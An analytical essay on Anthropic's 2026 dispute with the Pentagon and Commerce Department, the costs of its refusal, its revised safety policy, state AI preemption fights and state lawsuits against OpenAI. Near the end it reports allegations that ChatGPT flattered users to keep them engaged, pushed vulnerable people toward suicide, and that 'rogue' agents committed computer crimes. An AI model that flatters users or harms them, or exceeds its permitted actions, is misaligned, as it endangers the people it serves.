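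On September 28, three days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's remaining designation, CBS News published *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). CBS noted that Amodei was still calling for industry safeguards that Trump had rejected. No change at the Pentagon as a result of the dinner has become public. In an interview three weeks later, Michael ruled out Anthropic's return, according to Stan.

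Most of Anthropic's support still came from outside the administration. In October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, warning that it would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The Pentagon appears not to have changed its position by early December.

### Four explanations

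Each of the common explanations for the split predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The government needed the capability | Officials who most need Anthropic's models soften first, and lose interest if rivals catch up |
| Anthropic complied with a new demand | Officials soften after each concession, but only those whose demand it met |
| Personal contact | Officials soften after meetings, whatever the company has conceded |
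| Divided authority | Departments keep disagreeing until Trump settles the matter |

The **capability** of Anthropic's models explains the White House's softening in the spring well. Anthropic and the administration resumed contact within weeks of Mythos Preview's release, through the official most worried about banks. Lutnick's decision to restore Mythos 5 first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure also fits this explanation.

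The Pentagon's need for Claude didn't bring about a reconciliation with Anthropic. In March, insiders told Axios that Anthropic's AI was "vastly better for warfare" than any other and that its rivals could need months to come close (*How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*, 2026). If they were right, Hegseth should have been among the first to soften. Instead, he had the rivals adapt their models for military use, and by September those months had passed. The need for Claude may explain why the Pentagon took half a year to leave.

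**Compliance** is a better-supported explanation. Trump praised Anthropic after it took the models down. Lutnick eased the controls after it made repairs and promises, and said he trusted it because "they've done what we asked". Hegseth had asked for an "all lawful uses" clause and didn't get it. Compliance therefore explains why the White House softened and the Pentagon did not. It can't explain the renewed contact in April, since nobody had yet made the new demand.

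Calling Anthropic's actions in June "compliance" also gives the company slightly too much credit, because it could hardly have defied a formal order. Taking the models offline showed only that it would obey the law. The commitments it made afterwards are better evidence of cooperation.

Personal contact helped. Axios reports that poor communication and clashing personalities made the June dispute worse, and that Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over the first weekend. Trump's view of Amodei improved after they met. But Amodei's February meeting with Hegseth was also civil, and it ended with an ultimatum. Amodei's emails with Michael were polite until the day the designation arrived. Friendly conversation seems to have helped when the two sides had a technical problem they could solve, but not when they disagreed about who should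 decide.

**Authority was divided** within the administration in September. Lutnick and Michael contradicted each other in public within a day, and neither had to retract. A source told Axios that people saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. The friendlier officials also disagreed among themselves. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough.

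The Pentagon also played some part in the improvement in relations. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped test Anthropic's repairs, and Axios reported in late June that the Pentagon still had to approve Fable's return. Since Fable did return, the Pentagon presumably agreed that the public could safely use a model from a company it was calling a supply chain risk. It could consistently hold both positions, because a chatbot that refuses too many requests may be a serious problem for an officer even if it only annoys the public.

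But a division between departments doesn't explain why Commerce, which had imposed the harshest measure of the summer, became friendlier. Trump had announced the February ban himself and, as Hegseth's boss, could have ended the disagreement. He may agree with Hegseth about the military, or not care enough to overrule him. The government was also defending the label in court, where withdrawing it would have looked like an admission.

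Compliance therefore explains most of what happened after June. Mythos gave officials a reason to start talking, and because authority was divided, the Pentagon could hold out while Commerce softened its position.

### Did the White House forgive Anthropic or ask for something else?

There is little sign that the White House dropped its original complaint against Anthropic. Government lawyers were still defending Trump's February directive that summer, after he had praised the company. Civilian agencies could use Claude again because Judge Lin had blocked the directive, not because Trump withdrew it. Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" also stands.

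In February, the demand that mattered most to the White House was a contract term about weapons and surveillance. By the summer, it was that labs fix flaws quickly and let the government test powerful models early and approve the first customers. Anthropic met this demand partly with a new classifier that changes how Fable behaves for users everywhere, most of whom have no dealings with the American government. Brown's praise for the president's post was a small act of public support. Anthropic still hasn't accepted the Pentagon's contract terms.

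The new demand was also much easier for Anthropic to accept. It had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years and had long argued that other labs should do the same. Commerce had already switched off its best product, rather than just threatening a penalty, so Anthropic would probably have agreed to much more. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence that a lab can refuse the government on principle and later return to favour, because in June the government asked for something Anthropic mostly believed in.

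The dinner is better evidence of tolerance. Amodei was still asking for safeguards that Trump opposed, so by September Trump was evidently willing to see him despite the disagreement. But access to Trump hasn't gotten Anthropic back into the Pentagon, and Michael's influence has grown since the dinner. As a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, he now manages the whole government's relationship with the labs, including Anthropic, which he says the Pentagon won't take back.

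## What did refusing cost Anthropic, and have labs become quieter about safety?

Anthropic has lost the Pentagon as a customer, probably for as long as Hegseth and Michael run it. The contract was small, but in March the company feared that private firms would drop Claude to protect their own government business. Other labs had reason to watch closely, because a lab that expects refusal to be ruinous will sign the terms officials propose, and it may also decide that warning people about AI isn't worth the trouble.

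### What did Anthropic lose?

Anthropic warned in its lawsuit that "hundreds of millions" of dollars in near-term revenue were in danger, according to a summary by AllMind, a financial news aggregator. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded a larger estimate from the company, that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue if it could no longer do any business with federal agencies or defense contractors. Anthropic expected its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients to fall by 50 to 100 per cent.

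Anthropic had to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm, so it had a reason to estimate high. Its forecast also depended on every measure staying in force, but Judge Lin issued an injunction against most of them 27 days after Hegseth announced the boycott, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

The actual losses are harder to add up. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years. Many civilian agencies also cut Claude off within days. For example, the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls to block it, and the day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. But Anthropic had been offering Claude to agencies for $1, so it mostly lost a chance to build later sales there.

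The clearest loss among private customers involved a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract, which switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no part in the dispute over weapons. Defense contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for a way to end it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and some investors were also worried. Lin's account doesn't say how many of the customers who contacted Anthropic left.

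Companies that had built products on Claude were also affected. In May, the design software maker Figma told its investors that the dispute might hurt its sales to the government, because Claude runs the AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported the disclosure seven weeks after Lin's injunction. The injunction had evidently not reassured everyone, which is understandable because the government was appealing against it and one designation was still in force.

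### What did it earn?

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly over the same months. It rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The growth rate in that article implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, for a total of roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

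At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in the full value of the lost Pentagon agreement in about 26 hours. Its own price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by around $600 million between the second and third quarters, three times what the agreement could have brought in over two years.

The "multiple billions" were also a much larger share of Anthropic's business in the winter than they are now. If the company meant $3 billion, the threatened loss was more than a fifth of its annualised revenue in February, which was roughly $14 billion according to the aggregator Particle News. By the end of September, $3 billion was less than a tenth of what it had already earned that year. Anthropic could sincerely have feared in March that the loss would be crippling and found it bearable by the autumn, simply because the company had grown.

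Anthropic might have grown even faster without the ban. One reason to think the loss was modest is that the company didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted Claude, so it could give a departing customer's computing time to someone who was waiting. To meet demand, it was buying extra capacity at short notice and at high prices, which pushed it back into an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The totals also include people who subscribed to Claude out of sympathy, and nobody can separate them from programmers who wanted the coding tools.

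*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the prospectus Anthropic published in October showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Lost customers can't explain a loss five times the size of the company's sales, so this figure doesn't measure what refusing cost. In the third quarter, most of the net loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company's convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) had become more valuable.

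### What Anthropic told investors

Companies selling shares to the public must describe their risks, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which became public on October 26, do so. The filing warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

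Anthropic also told investors that its public positions and its executives' remarks were a business risk. They had drawn criticism from "influential political figures", and the company might face "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists forms this could take, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for staff. The filing also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that export controls will return.

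The warning about visas may simply reflect thorough drafting. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies routinely warn that a change of policy could hurt them, particularly if they sell to the government. Lawyers also like to list every conceivable risk, because shareholders can sue over one that the company left out.

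In a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw at the start of October, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February measures (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). American securities law makes it risky for a company to describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. So seven months after the ban, Anthropic was apparently not ready to say that it had suffered a material loss, although it had told a judge in March that billions were at stake.

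By then the boycott may not have been what worried investors most. Four days after the June export order, Roytburg (2026) published *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, under a headline stating that the government could shut the company down. The order took Anthropic's two best models away from every customer at once, which the Pentagon's measures never did. But it shouldn't be counted among the consequences of refusing the Pentagon's terms, since no public evidence shows that Commerce acted because of the February dispute.

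### Was refusing a good decision?

Under the rule from the opening section, a company gains by conforming when *C* < *B* + *q* × *P*, where *C* is the cost of conforming, *B* is the benefit it loses by refusing, *P* is the further penalty for refusing, and *q* is the chance of that penalty.

The rule uses profits, but Anthropic's claims are about revenue. The company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15 per cent. At that margin, *B*, the profit from the $200 million agreement, is about $30 million. If the boycott and the other measures would have cost $3 billion in sales, *P* is $450 million.

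| What the company expects if it refuses | Chance of the wider penalty | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| It loses the contract only | None | $30 million |
| It loses the contract and may face the boycott | One in five | $120 million |
| The same | One in two | $255 million |
| The same | Nine in ten | $435 million |

After Hegseth's ultimatum on February 24, Anthropic had to take the threat seriously, so the lower rows of the table apply. The boycott made refusing up to 14 times as expensive as losing the contract.

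These numbers are rough. The 15 per cent margin may be too low, since a lab doesn't spend less on research when it loses a customer, or too high, since a lab that is short of chips can sell the freed capacity to someone else. The larger uncertainty is what investors would have done. Particle News reported that they valued Anthropic at about $965 billion by the time it filed its first confidential draft for a share sale. One per cent of that is nearly $10 billion, far more than any row in the table, so a boycott that scared investors could have cost much more than the lost sales. If signing had made researchers quit or customers trust the company less, a resulting fall of 0.05 per cent in its value would also have cost more than the worst case in the table.

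Anthropic gave the court a different sort of reason, saying that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If it means this, it can't put a useful price on *C*, and can use the calculation only to work out how much keeping the limits will cost.

The penalty should count as a cost of refusing only to the extent that signing would have made it less likely, and this adjustment favours refusing. If Lin was right that accepting the clause wouldn't have saved Anthropic, signing would have given it very little protection, and the real cost of refusing was close to the $30 million in the first row. Amodei couldn't have known that on February 26, when Hegseth was telling him the opposite.

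In hindsight, Anthropic seems to have been able to afford its refusal, but that offers limited reassurance to a small lab. Anthropic could pay for litigation in two courts, had more demand than it could serve, and won an injunction in less than a month. A company that got half its revenue from defense contractors might have been in serious trouble before a judge had considered its case.

### Did Judge Lin find that anyone had gone silent?

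Lin wrote "Have Chilled Speech" in one of her headings, meaning that the measures had already discouraged people from speaking. But the evidence she gives under it is mostly about what the measures threatened to do.

She had two main sources besides Anthropic. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told her that the measures threatened to chill "open deliberation" and "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations, whose members feared similar treatment, described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. These are real harms, but they aren't examples of people keeping quiet.

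This was enough for the legal test, because Anthropic didn't have to identify anyone who had actually been deterred. So the finding is legally sound, but it is very little help in estimating how many researchers or executives have stayed quiet since February.

Briefs are also a poor way to find out whether people have gone quiet, because anyone frightened into silence wouldn't have signed one. The 38 employees who signed were willing to tell a federal court what they thought.

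### Who backed Anthropic in court?

Anthropic listed its supporters in its April brief in the Washington case. They included employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. Five technology trade associations also filed in support, as did free-speech groups and investors including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan in Trump's White House, joined a brief with several think tanks and writers.

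No frontier lab was on the list under its own name. OpenAI had said in February that the government shouldn't designate Anthropic, but a statement on its website committed it to much less than a brief would have. Companies are usually slow to help a competitor in court, and that may be the only reason the labs didn't join.

Google and Amazon were not on the list, although according to the same brief each owns at least 10 per cent of Anthropic and so stood to lose a great deal of money if the Pentagon crippled it. Google signed its own classified agreement with the Pentagon five days after the date of the brief, and Amazon's cloud business was in the May announcement. It is reasonable to suspect that they didn't want to annoy a customer during a negotiation. But both belong to trade associations that did file, and large companies often speak through an association when they agree with a cause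 but don't want to represent it publicly. Their absence is consistent with either fear or ordinary corporate habit.

The employees who signed the brief in a personal capacity took more risk than their employers did. Their names are in a public record that any official can read, while the companies can benefit from the argument without answering for it.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

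On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its main safety policy that dropped the policy's best-known promise. Despite the timing, the evidence doesn't support the explanation that the company was giving way under pressure.

The promise dated from 2023, when Anthropic's original policy set out levels of capability and the protections needed at each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. For example, if a model in training turned out to be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon while the company's security was still too weak to prevent the model's theft, Anthropic would normally have had to stop until it had fixed the security. The promise was never absolute, and from October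 2024 the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another frontier lab had passed the same capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety "roadmap", regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor described the revision as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, and quoted a board member who didn't want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

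The company gave two reasons and did not mention the Pentagon in either. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The ultimatum can't have caused the change. Hegseth set his deadline at the end of a meeting on the same day as the change, and a policy with rules for choosing external reviewers takes longer than an afternoon to write. The company's silence about the Pentagon proves little, since it might have left the Pentagon out even if pressure had played a part. Earlier pressure could have contributed, because a lab that might pause is an awkward supplier for a customer that wants new models quickly and with few limits on their use. The Pentagon had been demanding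 "all lawful uses" since the autumn, and Hegseth had written in January that he wanted new models within 30 days of release.

It seems unlikely that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause to placate the Pentagon. The promise limited what Anthropic would build, while the Pentagon's complaint was about what Anthropic let its customers do. Hegseth hadn't demanded that change, and two days after Anthropic made it, Amodei refused what Hegseth had demanded.

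By Anthropic's own account, federal policy indirectly helped to weaken the promise. The company said that pausing alone makes less sense when no law requires its rivals to pause too, and the administration has resisted binding laws of that kind. This does not mean that officials threatened the company into weakening the promise.

The argument for the change is that if one careful lab stops and three careless ones carry on, the world may end up with the same dangerous models from worse developers. The argument against it is that competitors were certain to be racing ahead by the time a pause was needed, so a promise that gives way to competition was never going to do much. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety promises worthless. Their reaction is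 understandable. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four more versions since February.

Within three days, Anthropic gave up a limit on itself but kept two limits on a customer. The two decisions make sense together if one considers what the company stood to lose. Amodei could expect it to survive without the Pentagon, but after a long pause it might no longer have been among the leading labs.

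### Have other labs gone quiet?

Other labs were moving in the same direction before the ban. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to work on weapons or surveillance. That April, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The head of Google DeepMind, like Amodei, had also suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Competition explains all of this at least as well as fear of the Pentagon does, and OpenAI and Google changed their policies long before the supply chain designation.

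Anthropic, the most outspoken lab, has not become quieter in public. After Hegseth's post, it called the designation unprecedented and warned that it set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. Amodei apologised in March for the tone of his leaked message to staff, but by June he was asking for a power to block unsafe models. In the October filing, the company told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue, although promising to speak out less would probably have helped its share price.

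Anthropic's critics don't seem to think it has been cowed either. In September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described lawmakers and the White House as losing patience with AI leaders in general, and summed up their message as "please shut up". That message implies that AI executives are still speaking out, but it's a complaint about how they talk, and they can irritate Washington without mentioning safety.

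There are small signs of caution. Stanciuc noticed that Anthropic's filing describes political attacks on the company without naming Trump, who had attacked Amodei online in September, calling him a "perfect little angel". Amodei and Altman have both softened their predictions about jobs. But both men's companies were preparing to sell shares, and lawyers want companies in that position to say less in general.

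Anthropic was also selective about regulation before Trump returned to office. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, California's stricter AI safety bill, in 2024 and endorsed the much weaker SB 53 a year later. Because Anthropic was already making moderate statements in 2024, fear may not explain every one it has made since February.

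The most direct evidence of self-censorship is Basu's report that people inside the labs worry about sounding anti-Trump when they warn of catastrophe, but there is no count of warnings that people decided not to give. The closest to a documented case is Google's withdrawal from the drone contest in February, when it cited resources to the government and didn't mention its ethics review. Google may have feared the Pentagon, or it may just have wanted to leave politely, as companies often do. Either way, it didn't give the Pentagon an argument about the ethics of drone swarms.

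## Does federal favour protect a lab from its other critics?

State legislatures can regulate an AI company, state attorneys general and injured users can sue it, customers can leave, and Congress can investigate. An executive deciding whether to conform would want to know how much of this the administration can prevent.

### Can Washington override state AI laws?

Preemption is the broadest protection the administration has tried to give the industry. Congress can displace state laws by passing a statute. A president can't do that alone, though he can sue states or withhold money from them.

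Republicans in Congress tried first, in 2025, by putting a ten-year ban on state AI laws in Trump's budget bill. Anthropic opposed the ban. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the Senate removed it almost unanimously on July 1, during a 27-hour session, and then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Nearly all Republican senators therefore voted against the ban, including those who supported Trump's budget.

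Senator Ted Cruz had championed the ban but voted against it, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said the ban could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Most Republican governors also opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

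Trump then used his own powers. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025 (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the text), gave officials several jobs:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
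- Other agencies had to consider whether they could make grants conditional on a state not passing or enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a federal law to preempt conflicting state laws, but leave alone those on child safety, most rules for data centres, and the states' own purchases of AI.

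The order treats states much as the administration treats companies, rewarding cooperation with money. It doesn't cancel any state law. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Inside the DOJ's new AI Litigation Task Force*, points out that creating the task force changes nothing for AI businesses until several further steps succeed.

### Colorado gives way

The only state law the order named was Colorado's, which required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes but exempted discrimination meant to advance "diversity".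 The law firm Proskauer, in *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026), thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

No court has decided whether the Justice Department was right. A federal court paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter law that relies on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit probably contributed to the change, but Colorado politicians were already trying to amend and delay the original law.

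xAI's challenge to the Colorado law is the closest the administration has come to fighting a state on behalf of one lab. But a win for xAI would have freed every AI developer from the law, including Anthropic, which the same Justice Department was then fighting in two courts. The administration's campaign against "woke AI" also explains its choice of case at least as well as any wish to help Musk.

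### What Congress has done since

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The most serious response came in June, in a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have been audited twice a year. A safety group quoted in the Roll Call article objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan had helped write it.

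The White House and Congress then discussed trading preemption for new child-safety legislation, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that they had no agreement or text by mid-June. On July 1 the FTC proposed the policy statement that Trump's order had required, arguing that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

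Obernolte and Trahan now back a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. These areas overlap with California's SB 53, although the word "new" may spare existing laws. In November Trahan called for weaker preemption, a federal "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in force.

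Suppose Congress gives developers 10 days to report a serious incident, while one state allows 3 days and another allows 30. Full preemption would cancel both state deadlines, while a federal floor would cancel only the 30-day one. But if a third state allows 20 days and demands a much more detailed report, someone has to decide whether its law is more protective, and the labs and the state will probably disagree.

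By early December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption law, and the administration had weakened one state's law without winning a ruling against it. In a separate case, a court upheld a California AI transparency law that xAI had challenged, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026).

All of these measures would have treated labs that conform and labs that don't the same, so a lab gains nothing by giving way to the Pentagon in the hope of preemption. The industry may still have a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

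### The states that sued OpenAI

OpenAI's most determined opponents in court have been mostly Republicans, even though the company accepted the Pentagon's terms and its president was a major Trump donor.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and collected children's data without their parents' consent. It accuses the company of deceptive trade practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance.

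Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The state says that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the total could reach $200 million, the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement.

Less than two weeks later, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI, which had confidentially filed to sell shares days earlier (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

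*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they weren't. They also object to chatbots that flatter users to keep them talking, and to "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

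Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that suing separately lets the attorneys general put their cases to local juries. Counting Florida, OpenAI faces cases in nine state courts. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning each case, and the results were independent, it would have only about a 13 per cent chance of winning all nine. The cases rely on much of the same evidence, so the real chance of winning them all is probably higher, but one bad verdict could still be expensive.

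The eight states' suits against OpenAI follow a method that worked against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that New Mexico won a $942 million award against Meta, and that a settlement with other states could cost the company up to $18 billion. Besides money, the eight states have asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. If granted, that request could let a county court limit OpenAI's research more tightly than any federal agency has.

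Private plaintiffs have also filed dozens of suits. In the same week as the eight states, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, and four other people sued the company over alleged harm from its products.

### Did the administration come to OpenAI's defence?

Federal favour apparently does not protect a lab from its other critics. The Justice Department took xAI's side in Colorado, but there is no public sign that it has taken OpenAI's side against any of the nine states. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI, reportedly on the same day the eight states sued.

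Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC had announced its investigation on September 30, one day after technology leaders signed the White House's AI accord. CBS News confirmed with the agency that it had sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, therefore received much the same treatment as Anthropic, which had refused them.

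The administration could still file a brief supporting OpenAI. The company will probably argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, and Trump's officials have their own objections to states that try to control a model's answers. But the brief would be awkward to write because Florida and the other states mostly rely on general consumer protection laws, which ban the same sort of deception the FTC is meant to punish. Florida's complaint also expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

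Preemption wouldn't have helped much either. Trump's order directed his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws and protections for minors in place. Any politician who wanted preemption to cover these cases would have to explain to parents why a state shouldn't sue over a child's death, and the 2025 vote suggests that very few Republicans would be willing to.

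### How much did the boycott hurt?

An agreement with the government can turn a lab's customers against it. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on February 27, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete the app.

The most widely repeated figure is that uninstalls rose by 295 per cent. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) explains that this was the one-day change in American uninstalls on February 28, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. About four times as many people deleted the mobile app that Saturday as on the Friday. The usual daily change was 9 per cent, so this was a real jump, but the percentage doesn't show how many people deleted the app, and that number could still be small.

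US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, while downloads of Claude rose. One-star reviews of ChatGPT also multiplied, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

An AI-written summary in OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) says more than 1.5 million people supported the campaign. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT had about 250 million daily users on mobile devices worldwide. If every supporter had been a daily user and left for good, OpenAI would have lost about 0.6 per cent of that audience. Some supporters presumably weren't daily users, and others may have come back. The Sensor Tower figures cover a single weekend, too short a period to show whether the boycott lasted.

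These numbers also don't measure general public opinion, because people who delete an app over a military contract care unusually strongly about it. Most Americans may have had no opinion on the dispute.

The boycott may have affected the contract more than OpenAI's finances. Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", and by the Monday it had negotiated stricter limits on surveillance. Employees and other critics were complaining at the same time, so the change can't be credited to the lost users alone. Still, the administration's favour did not keep those customers, who had left because of the agreement that won OpenAI that favour.

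### Did criticism follow party lines?

Federal favour clearly didn't protect labs from their critics over state regulation. Republican senators and governors helped defeat the moratorium on state regulation in 2025, and Republican attorneys general lead most of the cases against OpenAI. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat wrote the main preemption bill, and Democrats attacked their first draft.

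Criticism of the Pentagon's contracts looks more partisan, but there is less evidence to go on. Elizabeth Warren, who questioned Hegseth about the terms that OpenAI and the other suppliers accepted, is a Democrat. One senator's letter is a poor measure of Congress, though, and a libertarian Republican could have asked some of her questions about surveillance.

Closeness to Trump has drawn some new opponents, chiefly customers and at least one Democratic senator, and has not won over Republicans worried about children. The attorneys general had reasons to sue OpenAI regardless of its relations with the White House. ChatGPT is by far the best-known chatbot, and the Meta cases had just shown that such suits can succeed.

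### Are federal threats the ones that matter most?

An executive at a conforming lab could accept all of this and still think federal favour worth having, because the federal government can do more damage, and faster, than a lab's other critics. The events of June 12, 2026, support that view. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI that day, and the company had to start looking for documents but kept its products. That evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export order. Within hours Fable was offline for users everywhere, and it stayed offline for 18 days.

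State cases are much slower than the federal action against Anthropic, which came in a phone call and a letter. Attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 and settled in August 2026, which gave the company nearly three years to earn money, improve its product and negotiate. A state judge could order OpenAI to change something sooner, but the company would normally get to argue its side first.

The states, however, may be the bigger financial threat. Meta's settlement could cost up to 90 times the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement. Federal favour also helps less with building data centres than it seems to, because Trump's order would leave most state rules on them in place. A lab the White House favours may still have to win approval from a county that opposes the project.

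The argument also assumes that conforming protects a lab from the federal threats themselves. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this, since the company still limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and received an FTC subpoena. Nobody outside the government can tell whether OpenAI would have received an export order of its own if it had refused the request.

### What if the government changes?

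Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026 and will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. That figure covers far more than the AI labs, and investors may have feared new regulation of all the labs rather than retaliation against Trump's allies.

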